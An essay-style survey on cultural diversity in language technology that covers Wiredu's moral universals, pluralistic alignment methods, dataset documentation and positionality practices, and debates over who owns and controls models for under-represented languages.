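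The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu accepted that customs vary but rejected relativism. In *¿Existen los universales culturales?* (1988), he argues that there must be cultural universals, because people from different cultures do communicate and couldn't without them.

The argument depends on the claim that people can communicate only if they share some concepts. Wiredu thinks all humans share some concepts because, to survive, they all have to recognise familiar objects, group them under general concepts and infer what will happen next. These abilities are enough for learning a language, so anyone who can learn one human language can in principle learn any other.

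Languages still differ in ways that affect thought. In English, "chair" can become the abstract noun "chairness", which may tempt a philosopher to think that chairness is an object that exists in addition to particular chairs. In Akan, Wiredu's own language, the nearest equivalent means something like "the circumstance of something being a chair", which largely removes the temptation. Some sentences may therefore be untranslatable. But Wiredu argues that a person has to understand both languages to notice this, so an untranslatable sentence isn't necessarily unintelligible.

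He then argues that people who share concepts also share standards of reasoning. To understand a concept, people must know when it applies, which requires them to avoid contradiction and learn from experience. Peoples who can talk to each other can therefore argue rationally with each other.

None of this yields a moral rule, since two people can communicate well while one cheats the other. Wiredu argues separately for a moral universal. He says that for life in a society to be tolerable, the society must recognise the principle that people should show due concern for one another's interests. To test an action, they should imagine themselves in the position of those it affects and ask whether they could welcome the effect. He calls this principle sympathetic impartiality and compares it to the Golden Rule.

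Wiredu can then separate morality, which is the same everywhere, from custom, which varies. A custom that breaks a moral rule is wrong, whatever the society thinks of it. Wiredu (2005), in *Reflections on Cultural Diversity*, gives slavery as an example, while monogamy, polyandry and polygamy all pass his test. He concludes that the Christian missionaries who condemned Ghanaian polygamy as immoral were imposing their own custom.

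Fayemi (2010) discusses several objections in *Cultural Universals and Particulars in the Philosophy of Kwasi Wiredu*. Barry Hallen warns that translators tend to favour the meanings of their own language, so they may mistake English concepts for universal ones. This is a serious worry for models trained mostly on English. Odera Oruka argues that morality doesn't require sympathy, because rational self-interest is enough to make people cooperate. Molefe, in *African Ethics and Partiality*, objects that impartiality doesn't fit the high value that African moral thought places on the family. The parent might agree with Molefe and say that a daughter owes her family something she wouldn't owe a stranger.

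For the marriage request, it matters most who imagines being in the other person's place. Wiredu tests polygamy by asking whether a man about to take a second wife would accept the arrangement if he were a wife. Wiredu expects a sincere yes, but he doesn't ask the wife. A father could say just as sincerely that in his daughter's place he would trust his parents' choice.

Wiredu cites a joke by George Bernard Shaw that suggests a better test. Doing to others what you want for yourself may not help them, Shaw says, because their tastes may differ from yours. So the father should imagine having his daughter's wishes as well as her position, and the surest way to learn her wishes is to ask her. On this reading, sympathetic impartiality rules out forcing her to marry. It doesn't settle how hard her parents may try to persuade her, or whether parents should look for husbands for their daughters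 at all.

Mwesigwa, who applies Wiredu's ideas to testing AI, says the task is to describe universals and also relate them to their particulars. For example, the principle that a woman's consent matters could be universal, while local manners may determine whether her silence means yes, no or a wish to avoid a quarrel.

### Who speaks for a culture?

A chatbot that tried to follow the local norm would have to identify one, even though people within a culture disagree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* lists neglect of this diversity among the objections to relativism, and the same objection applies to deferring to local norms. Oh and colleagues give the example of gun control. ChatGPT tended to frame the subject around individual liberty, which researchers have described as a predominantly American position, but a model that adopted this as "the American view" would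 leave out the many Americans who put public safety first.

Majorities can hide disagreement between the people who benefit from a norm and those it disadvantages. Suppose a community has equal numbers of men and women, and 80% of the men but only 40% of the women think a daughter should accept her parents' choice. Overall, 60% support the norm. A chatbot that followed the majority would tell the daughter that her culture expects her to agree, even though most of the women in it disagree with the norm.

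The norm that officials or elders state may be even less representative, and it is often easier to find in writing. State media supply a large share of the web pages in some languages (see section 3).

If an act is right whenever a society's norms approve of it, a reformer who opposes an accepted norm is wrong by definition until enough people change their minds. A relativist can reply that reformers often appeal to other values in their own tradition, or show that a custom rests on a false belief. This describes many reforms well, but it also means that a culture contains arguments against its own norms, and a chatbot that repeats only the prevailing norm will leave those arguments out.

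Not every dissenter speaks for the oppressed. The daughter may be happy for her parents to look for a husband but dislike this man. She may also live in a different country from her parents, so "local" norms could mean those of her home or theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers who treat morality as partly relative need to explain such cases, where individuals dissent or belong to groups with conflicting values.

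### A floor of human rights

One way to protect dissenters is to set a minimum that no local norm can override, and let customs vary above it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights states that marriage requires the free and full consent of both spouses. With that as the minimum, the chatbot could help the parent explain what they like about the man, suggest that the two of them meet, or ask the daughter for her reasons. It would refuse to help with threats, lies or a plan to take away her passport. It could follow local custom on whether relatives make the introductions.

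Critics object that rights language is itself parochial. In 1947, during the United Nations debate about universal human rights, the American Anthropological Association declared that moral values are relative to cultures and that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's. The objection has force because outsiders have presented their own customs as universal principles. Wiredu's examples include the missionaries and, more recently, Western donors who made multi-party elections a condition of aid, although many African societies traditionally governed by consensus, which he thinks is equally compatible with morality.

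But Wiredu's work also provides the best reply to the objection. He calls slavery a human rights abuse because it violates the Golden Rule, and he believes that many cultures, possibly all, have some version of that rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *African Ethics* similarly argues that Akan moralists intended maxims such as "To possess virtue is better than gold" for all human societies. Universal moral claims are therefore not exclusively Western. Nor did all anthropologists accept the 1947 position, and some have since campaigned for human rights. The daughter herself may also invoke the right to refuse, in which case a chatbot could hardly call the objection foreign.

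This reply works best for a short list of rights, because a longer one is more likely to include somebody's customs, as the missionaries' list did. But a short list settles fewer disagreements. Everyone may agree that the daughter must consent and still disagree about whether her consent would be free if her mother had threatened never to speak to her again. Somebody has to decide what counts as free consent, and for a chatbot that will usually be the developer.

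### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to reflect differences in people's values. The model can present the range of reasonable answers, take on a perspective that someone specifies, or give each answer as often as a chosen population would.

They call a model that presents the range "Overton-pluralistic", after the Overton window, a political term for the ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. For a question x, the window is the set of all reasonable answers:

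W(x) = {y : y is a reasonable answer to x}

An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Developers may add restrictions, for example for safety. If asked about the marriage, the chatbot would explain that some people would urge the daughter to reconsider, some would ask a relative to mediate, and others would drop the subject.

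The weak point of this rule is its definition of "reasonable". Where much of the population believes that daughters must obey, "she has no right to refuse" would count as reasonable, so the rule needs something like a minimum set of rights to exclude it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. That would help keep a view with little support from appearing to have more, but it wouldn't exclude a harmful view that is popular.

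A "steerable" model answers from a perspective that someone specifies, such as a religion or a school of ethics. The parent could ask for advice based on the family's faith, and a good answer might draw on what that faith teaches about patience as well as obedience. Letting users specify a perspective respects them more than guessing their values. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that somebody must decide which perspectives to allow, and that broad labels encourage stereotypes.

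The marriage request raises another difficulty because the parent steers the chatbot but the daughter receives the letter. Her freedom to steer a chatbot of her own is a fair answer if both have equal access and equal power, but a well-written reply is not enough for a daughter who depends on her parents for money or housing.

A "distributionally pluralistic" model gives each answer as often as members of a chosen population would. This prevents minority views from disappearing, but it makes little sense for advice. If 60% of a community would tell the parent to keep pressing and 40% would say that the daughter should decide, the chatbot would recommend pressure in six conversations out of ten, and the advice the parent received would depend on chance. Sorensen and colleagues concede that the method reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and that a general chatbot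 has no obvious population to match. They recommend the method for tasks such as simulating a survey.

In any case, models have not been good at matching the distribution of people's answers. Sorensen and colleagues found that post-training generally moved older models' answers further from people's. For Gemma 7B, the distance from Japanese survey answers rose from 0.33 to 0.51 on the 0-to-1 scale explained in section 5. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) notes that many researchers have measured such mismatches, but few have tried to train models to match the distribution of human values.

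### Keeping disagreement visible

Developers could also record who disagrees with whom, and why, instead of merging everyone's judgements into one score. Murray-Rust and colleagues favour the similar principle of keeping several divergent views of the world open rather than reducing them to a consensus.

For testing models, Sorensen and colleagues propose a "jury", in which the developer estimates each member's rating of an answer separately and only then combines the ratings with an explicit formula. One family of formulas is:

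w = ( (1/n) Σ j_i^(1−α) )^(1/(1−α))

Here j_i is the rating from juror i, n is the number of jurors, and α sets how much weight the least satisfied jurors get. When α is 0, w is the ordinary average. At α = 1, where the formula is undefined, w is the geometric mean. As α grows further, w approaches the lowest rating.

Suppose four parents and one daughter rate two letters out of 10. The parents each give a forceful letter 9, and the daughter gives it 1. All five give a gentler letter 6. The forceful letter has the higher average, 7.4 to 6. At α = 1 it narrowly loses, 5.8 to 6, and at very high values of α it loses about 1 to 6. The formula doesn't determine which α is right, and the result also depends on who is on the jury. But anyone who dislikes the result can see which choices produced it, which isn't possible with an ordinary pooled score.

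Ali and colleagues, whose study of American and German raters appeared in section 4, provide some evidence about what is lost when judgements are merged. Their raters disagreed about 85.3% of the answers. When raters judged an answer emotionally aware, they also judged it toxic about a fifth of the time. The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained models on the results. The table shows how much each method changed toxicity compared with untrained models, and a rough upper limit on the number of labels it could use.

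| How the ratings were combined | Labels available | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average them | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Take one person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Use only unanimous ratings | about 260 | −0.039 |

Unanimous ratings may have done badly partly because there were so few. That can't explain why averaging beat majority voting, since both produce at most one label per answer. Ratings of 1, 1 and 4 become 1 under majority voting and 2 under averaging, so the dissenter affects the average. But averaging also hides the disagreement, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. The experiment therefore supports counting dissenters' ratings more clearly than it supports keeping them separate.

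Ali and colleagues also found that adding a second training goal weakened progress on the first without clearly helping the second. Training for low toxicity alone reduced toxicity by 0.243, while training for both low toxicity and high emotional awareness reduced it by 0.159, about a third less. Emotional awareness rose by 0.084 with the combined training and by 0.068 with low-toxicity training alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

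The results also depended on who did the rating. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings had a similar lead over those trained on Black participants'. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, and although it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, its scores may favor what liberal and White raters consider emotionally aware, so these gaps don't show that those raters are better judges.

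Ali and colleagues conclude that including more perspectives makes models safer, so developers needn't trade off safety against inclusion. Their results support this for toxicity, as measured by one automated judge. The study didn't test whether the people who disagreed were more satisfied with the resulting models.

To keep disagreement visible in a conversation, the chatbot would tell the parent that the daughter's refusal is a real answer, and that families with similar customs disagree about how far to press. But the parent asked for a letter, and any letter has to take some position. The chatbot could reasonably offer one that gives the parents' reasons honestly, asks for the daughter's, and says that the decision is hers. That takes a side on who decides, which the parent may resent, but the chatbot can acknowledge that it is taking a side and let the parent argue back.

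Developers could check such a policy by reversing the roles, as Wiredu's test suggests. If the daughter asked the same chatbot for help with saying no, it should take her parents' reasons as seriously as it took hers when it wrote to her. The two requests would still differ in one respect, because her refusal settles the matter even if her parents insist.

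## Reflective practices for building language technology

Reversing the roles in a request tests a choice that developers know they have made. They make many others without noticing, because those choices look like ordinary engineering. Researchers have proposed several routines for finding them. To see what each routine could change, suppose a team is building an assistant that drafts Korean workplace email. The team has to find example emails, hire raters, decide what counts as a good draft and test the result. At any of these points, it could assume without discussion that shorter emails are better.

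### Naming the language

The easiest practice is to follow the Bender Rule and name the language of the data, even if it is English. If the email team bought a program that scores "email quality", they would see from the word "English" in its documentation that it might not work on Korean.

Ducel and colleagues (2022) checked how many papers follow the rule of naming the language they study in *Do we Name the Languages we Study?* They labelled nearly 1,000 papers from two conferences by hand and trained classifiers to label the rest. At LREC, a conference on language resources, 80% to 90% of papers named their language, compared with 60% to 70% at ACL, the field's main conference. These shares were stable over the periods studied, apart from an improvement at ACL in 2020 that may reflect Bender's essay of the year before. Since many researchers don't even name the language they study, the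 more demanding routines will probably be hard to establish.

### Data statements

Naming a dataset's language, such as Korean, doesn't specify which variety it contains or who produced the texts. Bender and Friedman, in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018), asked dataset builders to write a fuller description, ideally while they are still collecting the data. It explains why they chose the texts and covers the language variety, the people who produced the texts, the people who labelled them, the situation and intended audience, and the genre and topic. Anyone who later uses the dataset should include a summary of 60 to 100 words that points to the full description.

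One example of a data statement describes a collection of about 19,000 English tweets labelled for hate speech. The builders took their first search terms from suggestions in feminist Facebook groups, and about 23% of the tweets were reactions to one Australian television show. Of the 16 expert annotators, 12 had Danish as their only native language. A developer who wanted to moderate a Kenyan forum would have good reason to hesitate before using the data. The statement also records gaps in what was known, including that the only information about the other 1,065 annotators was where they lived.

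For the email assistant, a data statement would show who wrote the example emails and to whom. If they came from a textbook, the assistant would learn what its author recommends. If they all came from one conglomerate, it would learn that company's habits. Knowing this, the team could also collect emails from start-ups, or market the assistant only to large companies. If there are only a few writers, a detailed description could identify individuals, so Bender and Friedman suggest giving ranges instead of exact values and asking people's permission.

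They illustrate the benefit with an invented case. A hospital in Abuja adopts an American system that looks for signs of disease outbreaks in tweets. Its language detector was trained on edited American and British text, so it discards most local tweets as "not English". Data statements for every component would have let the hospital's staff spot the mismatch before they installed the system. The story is plausible, since real detectors confuse Nigerian Pidgin with English, but it depends on staff having the time and knowledge to read documentation for a component they didn't build.

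Bender and Friedman also imagined how their proposal could backfire if the field's main association made standardised data statements compulsory in 2028. Reviewers would reject papers from under-represented regions because their statements were missing or incomplete, and other researchers would avoid building new datasets because they could copy the statement of an old one. Bender and Friedman therefore recommended widespread voluntary use and mentoring before any standard was set.

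*Data Statements* (McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman, 2024) describes a later test of whether practitioners could write these statements. In 2020, 38 practitioners from 16 countries brought 29 datasets, just over half of them in English, to an online workshop. They wrote statements and reviewed one another's, and the researchers revised the format in response. The researchers left the question of whether people adopt the format to future work, and pointed out that documentation tools do no good if nobody uses them. The workshop is evidence that people can write data statements, but not that reading one changes how anyone builds a system.

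### Statements about researchers and systems

In a positionality statement, researchers describe how their own backgrounds may have shaped their work. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part One* (2024), a guide for AI projects, recommends this kind of reflection for whole teams. Members consider what insights their backgrounds give them and what assumptions they may be making without noticing. If the email team did this at the start, it might realise that all its members are managers, who receive deferential emails more often than they write them. It could then recruit a junior employee, whereas if it waited until it was writing up the results, it could only disclose the problem.

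Most evidence about positionality statements comes from published papers, and much of it is discouraging. In 2024, the chairs of FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, recommended that authors include one, and many more did. *Disclosure without Engagement* (Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas, 2025) examines all the statements at the conference from 2018 to 2024. Some authors wrote thoughtful statements, but others listed their identities without discussing how these affected the research. Few considered the influence of working for a company. Some used their identity to excuse their choices of method. The email team would be doing the same if it tested the assistant on three colleagues and explained that its perspective was "situated in Seoul".

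Human–computer interaction and software engineering have the same problem. In *Exploring Positionality in HCI*, Singh, Dechant and colleagues reviewed eleven years of papers from the CHI conference, surveyed 75 researchers, and found that people often saw positionality statements as a box-ticking exercise. *Integrating Positionality Statements in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2024) reports that the statements were often brief and that most papers didn't discuss how the authors' positions might have affected the research. Schroeder and colleagues worry that disclosing an identity without explaining its relevance encourages stereotyping, since a reader who learns only that an author is a Korean woman has to guess how that affected the research.

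Revealing an identity may also do disproportionate harm to marginalised researchers, according to *Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups* (2022). The paper adds that a statement doesn't have to list identities and doesn't make research legitimate. McMillan-Major and colleagues listed none, but wrote that all of them had previously helped to develop documentation tools for datasets, so readers know they have a stake in such tools succeeding.

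The author guide that ACM FAccT (2026) published for its next conference makes positionality statements optional. Authors must omit a statement from the anonymous version if it could reveal who wrote the paper. This protects authors, but it also means reviewers will often judge a paper without seeing its statement.

Conti and Seele (2025) propose extending the practice to AI systems. As Murray-Rust and colleagues describe the proposal, programmers would state their assumptions and political biases in an "AI Positionality Statement" that warns users how these may skew the system's answers. The weakness is that programmers can report only what they know about themselves or have found by testing. For example, a programmer who has never thought about seasonal greetings won't list their assumptions about them.

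A statement based on tests would be more useful than one such as "our developers value harmony." An employee who reads "Drafts assume that the recipient outranks you" knows when to edit. Users might still ignore such a statement. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues described earlier, showing people a chart of a model's values did not reliably reduce their dependence on the model.

### Finding positions in the labels

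Data scientists can also practice what Cambo and Gergle (2022) call "computational reflexivity", examining how their own choices and their annotators' perspectives shape a model. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the aim is to describe a model's social position in relation to where people developed it and where they will use it. One technique, annotator fingerprinting, infers annotators' perspectives from patterns in their labels.

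Suppose ten raters judge 200 draft emails. Six nearly always reject drafts without a greeting, and the other four accept them. The team could check which group's preference the trained assistant follows, and offer two styles instead of following the majority. But the team can't tell from the labels alone why the raters disagree. The six may be older, work for more formal companies or have read the instructions more strictly. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, object that inferring people's characteristics from their labels turns workers into "objects of prediction" and leaves out the workers' own explanations of their judgements.

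Santy and colleagues (2023) developed NLPositionality, a method for existing datasets. As Murray-Rust and colleagues explain, people from diverse groups relabel the dataset, and the researchers measure whose labels are most similar to the original ones. If managers agreed with the original labels on 90 of 100 drafts and new employees agreed on 65, the email team would know that its dataset reflects managers' judgement. It could then collect more labels from new employees.

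The comparison doesn't settle whose labels the team should use. Managers may be the best judges of whether a draft would offend a manager, but not of whether a new employee would feel comfortable sending it. Researchers using this method also find only the differences they think to look for. If nobody compares large companies with small ones, a disagreement between them will go unnoticed.

### Asking annotators how they reached a judgement

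Arzberger and colleagues asked annotators to explain how their background affected each judgement while they were making it, a method called reflexive annotation. They tried it with 30 workers recruited online, who judged the fairness of two English advertisements, one for a secretary and one for a beauty product.

The workers first gave their ethnicity, gender and any disability, then noted how these had affected their lives. Next they rated each text. Finally, they highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, linked each passage to one or more aspects of their identity, and explained the connection. Five also gave hour-long interviews.

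The explanations contained information that a list of demographics would have left out. One Black woman mentioned her gender when she criticised the job advertisement and her ethnicity when she criticised the beauty advertisement. An ordinary dataset would have recorded both her gender and her ethnicity beside each rating. The beauty advertisement's promise of "flawless fairness" made one woman feel good because she was unhappy with her skin, while another took it to mean that she wasn't pretty enough. A third woman had called the job advertisement "very fair", but on reflection she noticed that its demand for native English speakers could exclude perfectly fluent bilingual people.

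The study can't show how often reflection changes a judgement, because it had no comparison group that rated the texts without reflecting. Asking people to attach an identity may also have led them to supply one that mattered little. One woman complained that the beauty advertisement excluded people on low incomes, but she labelled the passage "gender". The researchers also filled both texts with obvious cues about fairness. They didn't train a model on the results, so it is unknown whether reflexive annotation improves a model.

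Reflecting in this way is clearly demanding for the workers. One man said that recalling his childhood was emotional, and a white woman felt guilty about her advantages. Another woman was uneasy until she learned that the recruitment platform wouldn't share her data. Some workers gave minimal answers, such as just "Women", which Arzberger and colleagues interpret as a choice not to put in more effort. They also warn that details that look harmless separately can identify a person when combined.

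The task took 32 minutes on average, or 16 minutes per text, and paid £9 an hour. At that pace, the 68,371 ratings in the PRISM dataset would have taken about 18,000 hours. This overstates the time needed, because workers would do the introductory exercises only once. Even so, Arzberger and colleagues sensibly suggest reserving the method for high-stakes or morally complex cases.

The email team could use it on a few dozen drafts that divide its raters. One rater might write that she is the youngest in her department and would never dare to leave out the greeting, and another that his manager finds greetings a waste of time. The team would learn that the assistant should ask about the recipient before drafting anything. The team should probably not recruit these raters through their employers, because few people would admit to resenting their company's hierarchy if their manager might read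 the answer.

### Designing the task with the people who will use it

All these routines take the task as given. In co-design, the people who will use a system help decide what it should do and how to judge it. Oh and colleagues recommend co-design for evaluation, and say that it should go further than hiring more varied annotators. One reason is that outsiders don't know what they are missing. Korean employees might tell the team that they can easily write a leave request but struggle to turn down a request from a superior. Or they might want a program that only checks their honorifics before they send a message. The team could learn this from a few workshops before collecting any data, and might then build a different product.

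Academic researchers have less freedom to start from local needs. Oh and colleagues report that those working on other languages feel pressure to establish a task in English first, or to build two datasets, one of them in English. But a task such as working out who outranks whom in a Korean conversation would lose much of what makes it worth studying if it were adapted to English.

Some evidence suggests that local involvement changes the results. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, a review by Bagheri Nezhad, describes a Danish project in which machine-translated data was inadequate for testing whether models understood Danish culture, and data from native speakers worked better. This supports having local people write the test data, which is less than co-design. HESEIA, a dataset about social bias that researchers designed with schools in Latin America, is closer to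 co-design. According to the review, this kind of cooperation changed which stereotypes, harms and everyday situations the tests covered.

Co-design is slow, and it can be a token gesture. If the email team has already fixed the features and the launch date, workshop participants can only approve them. A fair test of real participation is whether the participants could make the team drop a feature. Even then, they wouldn't represent all Korean employees, and junior staff who work late every evening are the least likely to attend. Bagheri Nezhad warns that participation is "not a magic solution", and asks researchers to report whose judgements they used and which disagreements remained.

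### Reporting in layers

Bagheri Nezhad proposes replacing a single score for cultural competence with a five-layer report. The table applies each layer to the email assistant.

| Layer | Common shortcut | What the email team could report |
|---|---|---|
| Who is represented | A country or language label | Whether the emails are translations, and which ranks and industries they come from |
| Kind of question | Multiple choice only | Results for full drafts and for choices between two drafts, with an analysis of the errors |
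| Realism | Isolated text questions | Performance over a whole exchange, including the superior's reply |
| Community validation | Scoring by experts or a program | Verdicts from Korean employees, including where they disagreed |
| Adaptation | "Tuned for Korean" | Who supplied the training examples, and which users got worse drafts afterwards |

The report would limit what the company can honestly claim. If the team tested only leave requests to superiors, the company couldn't advertise an assistant for "Korean business communication". Bagheri Nezhad also recommends updating tests as customs change. An email greeting that is normal today may seem old-fashioned in ten years.

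*Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* assembles these recommendations from other people's studies and doesn't test the complete protocol. A small team would struggle to carry out all of it for every release. But the first layer takes little work, because the team should already know where its emails came from, and that information may show which other layer is most urgent.

### More examples or other ways of knowing

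A team could follow all these reporting rules and still judge every email by a standard that its users don't share. In *Plurification in/of language technology*, Koch and Giunchiglia (2026) argue that adding examples of "other cultures" isn't enough to align a system with those cultures, and that developers also have to make room for several "locally grounded ways of knowing".

Suppose the team adds 100,000 Korean emails to its training data but keeps scoring drafts by how quickly a reader can find the request. The assistant would learn from the emails to include a greeting, then get a lower score because the greeting delays the request. Adding more emails won't remove this conflict. The team would have to ask Korean employees what they think an email should achieve and how they can tell whether it has. Someone might answer that a good request leaves the relationship in order even if the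 manager refuses it, which the team can't measure by timing readers.

Koch and Giunchiglia distinguish five places where such differences matter: the software, the texts and categories it learns from, the surrounding norms and local knowledge, the economic arrangements behind it, and the settings where people use it. They find that most attempts to bring culture into NLP change only the data or the output.

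One of their software examples is Giunchiglia's Universal Knowledge Core, which stores concepts in a layer meant to belong to no particular language and links each language's words to them. A program could then go from Korean to Swahili without going through English, and it would be clear where one language has no word for a concept. This reduces the dependence on English, but somebody still has to decide what counts as one concept, and that decision isn't neutral. For example, a Korean opening that greets the reader and acknowledges their rank could count as one concept or two.

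Koch and Giunchiglia selected their cases to illustrate their framework and didn't compare systems built in different ways, so their claim remains untested. Examples still matter, since Zhang and colleagues found that models learn to favour particular values much better when their training includes deliberately varied answers. But while developers can use examples to teach an assistant a convention, they can't use them to decide whether following it should count as success.

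Local knowledge may also include views about when to use a machine. Korean employees might welcome an AI assistant's help with leave requests but feel that a colleague who has lost a parent should get a message somebody wrote personally. Workshops could reveal this preference early, but the assistant will keep offering to write condolences unless someone with authority over the product agrees to remove the feature.

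## Who builds, owns and controls language technology

Participants in a workshop can ask a company to remove a feature, but the company decides whether to do it. Speakers of a whole language are often in the same position. An organisation that promises to include a language may mean only that people will be able to use it with a system. It may instead mean that the system will serve the speakers well, or that the speakers will have control, and can decide whether anyone collects data in their language, what developers build from it and who may use the result.

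Language technology can cover more languages without any change in who controls it. In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a program that transcribes speech in many languages. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that its training data included 1,381 hours of te reo Māori, the language of New Zealand's Indigenous people, out of 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) work for Te Hiku Media, a Māori tribal radio station that builds its own language technology. In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, they called it ground-breaking that one model could transcribe so many languages, but they wanted to know where the recordings came from. In a passage quoted by Willison (2023), they also asked who had given OpenAI the right to build something from Indigenous data and release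 it to everyone.

OpenAI let anyone download Whisper, its speech recognition model. This gives Māori developers some technical control, since they can adapt the model and run it on their own machines. But everyone else can do the same, and a speaker who objects can't withdraw copies that have already been downloaded.

The main ways of bringing a language into AI differ in what they cost, how well they work and who is in charge.

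| Route | Cost | Quality | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add data to a global model | Low for speakers, apart from the work of supplying data | Usually the best for large languages | The company |
| Train an existing open model further | Moderate | Better local defaults, but sometimes less knowledge | A local team, within limits set by the original model |
| Train a national model from scratch | High | Depends heavily on the budget | A government or university |
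| Build a community tool for one task | Modest computing, but years of collecting and checking | Can be very good at that task | A community organisation |

### Adding languages to global models

On 21 September 2026, 60 organisations adopted a five-year goal of enabling an estimated 3.4 billion speakers of underrepresented languages to use AI "in their own language and voice". The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists the signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, the OpenAI Foundation, African and Indian groups such as Masakhane, Lelapa AI and AI4Bharat, and the British foreign ministry. Te Hiku Media is not on the list. The signatories plan to build shared data under open licences, turn it into tools that any developer can use, measure progress, and protect privacy, consent and data sovereignty.

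Large companies can pay for data collection on a scale few communities could afford. According to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026), Google is funding a project to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district of India. Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments admitted that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular". A secretariat will track what each member of the Gates Foundation's coalition has promised, but the coalition hasn't yet decided how it will govern itself.

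The Gates Foundation's commitment, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, also leaves the terms of consent unsettled. It promises to collect data with consent and to support local ownership, but doesn't specify who can consent on behalf of a community, whether they can change their minds, or what would happen to a model already trained on their data. Open licences make consent harder to withdraw. Creative Commons licences, the most common kind for datasets, are irrevocable, so a community that regretted its decision could stop publishing the data but couldn't cancel the rights of people who already had it.

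One signatory, the Mozilla Data Collective, offers an alternative. ABC News describes it as a platform where communities can share datasets on their own terms. It is not yet clear whether the coalition will count such data towards its "open language layer".

The goal measures coverage and service. It also counts people rather than languages, so one language with 50 million speakers counts as much as 500 languages with 100,000 speakers each. That is a defensible way to help the most people quickly, but the coalition could reach its target while leaving out most of the world's languages. CODI (2026), a signatory that campaigns for a multilingual internet, wants developers to test their systems in low-resource languages. It also wants platforms to open access so that language communities can build on the results. Open access would give communities some control if they have the staff and computers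 to use it.

### Regional and national models

AI Singapore, a government-funded programme that also joined the coalition, trained its first SEA-LION models for South-East Asian languages from scratch in 2023. It built later versions by further training open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba on regional text, which is much cheaper. In November 2025, a version based on Alibaba's Qwen scored highest among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's own set of tests for the region. That ranking doesn't show whether SEA-LION would serve someone in Jakarta better than a leading commercial chatbot. AI Singapore can choose what text to add, but Alibaba chose the original training text and might not release its next model.

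Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre avoided this dependence by training their own model, Apertus, from scratch. They released it in September 2025, along with the code and the means to reconstruct the training corpus. About 40% of the corpus is in languages other than English, including Romansh. They also honoured website owners' requests not to be crawled. According to their technical report, Apertus performs close to the best fully open models on multilingual tests, which is an easier standard to meet than matching the best commercial models.

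In the Portuguese test described earlier, Gervásio, the local model, did slightly better than Google's global model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, when nothing in the question pointed to Portugal, but much worse when the instructions told both models to assume a Portuguese context. Judging by this test, a Portuguese ministry could get better answers by adding one sentence to Gemini's system prompt than by using Gervásio. But Google could withdraw Gemini 2.5 Flash or change its price, whereas the ministry could keep running Gervásio on its own computers.

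### Does a national model solve the problem?

One argument for national systems is that they let countries control where their data goes. In Massey University's *AI speaks English*, the computer scientist Surangika Ranathunga points out that Sri Lankans who use Google Translate send their text to overseas systems they don't control. She wants countries to build and host their own. With a grant from Google, her team has spent three years preparing more than 100,000 matching sentences in Sinhala, Tamil and English. The Sri Lankan government is considering using this work to build translation systems.

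Such a system would move control from a foreign company to a state, but not necessarily to the people who speak the language. Sri Lanka's government fought Tamil separatists for 26 years, until 2009. A Tamil speaker could welcome better translation and still trust a ministry's server no more than Google's. Their trust would depend largely on who could read the text people submitted and whether Tamil institutions had any say in running the system.

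New Zealand raises the same difficulty. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022) quotes a definition of data sovereignty as managing information under the laws and customs of the nation-state where it is located. By that definition, recordings of Māori elders on a government server in Wellington would be sovereign data even if the elders' descendants had no say over them. The New Zealand state also has a poor record with their language. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 150 years of deliberate attempts to assimilate Māori and remove the language. Te Hiku Media therefore bases data sovereignty on the customs of the tribes it serves.

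Governments also have an interest in what a model writes. China openly requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and a government that pays for a model can apply less visible pressure. But a model does not necessarily reflect the outlook of the country where it was developed. In the survey comparison described earlier, the model closest to American answers came from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

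Citizens of a democracy can at least vote out a government that misuses a national model, which they can't do to a foreign company's board. Voting gives less protection to a minority that is always outvoted. A national model would protect minorities better if its makers published its data and rules, as the makers of Apertus did, and if minority institutions could keep custody of their own recordings.

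### Community-led work

Masakhane, a network of African researchers and volunteers founded in 2019, takes its name from an isiZulu phrase meaning "we build together". Its participants collect texts, train translation programs and judge the results in languages they speak. Their paper *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020) reported benchmarks for more than 30 African languages, with human evaluations for about a third of them. Some contributors had no formal training in the field. Africans lead the research, but Masakhane publishes most of its work openly, so companies anywhere can use much of it.

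Te Hiku Media keeps much tighter control. Five tribes in the far north of New Zealand own it collectively, and it has archived its broadcasts since 1990. By 2017 it had thousands of hours of recordings, many of elders speaking the local form of Māori. Transcribing them by hand was laborious, so Te Hiku decided to teach computers to do it. *Power to the People* (2022) recounts that Māori speakers recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in ten days in 2018.

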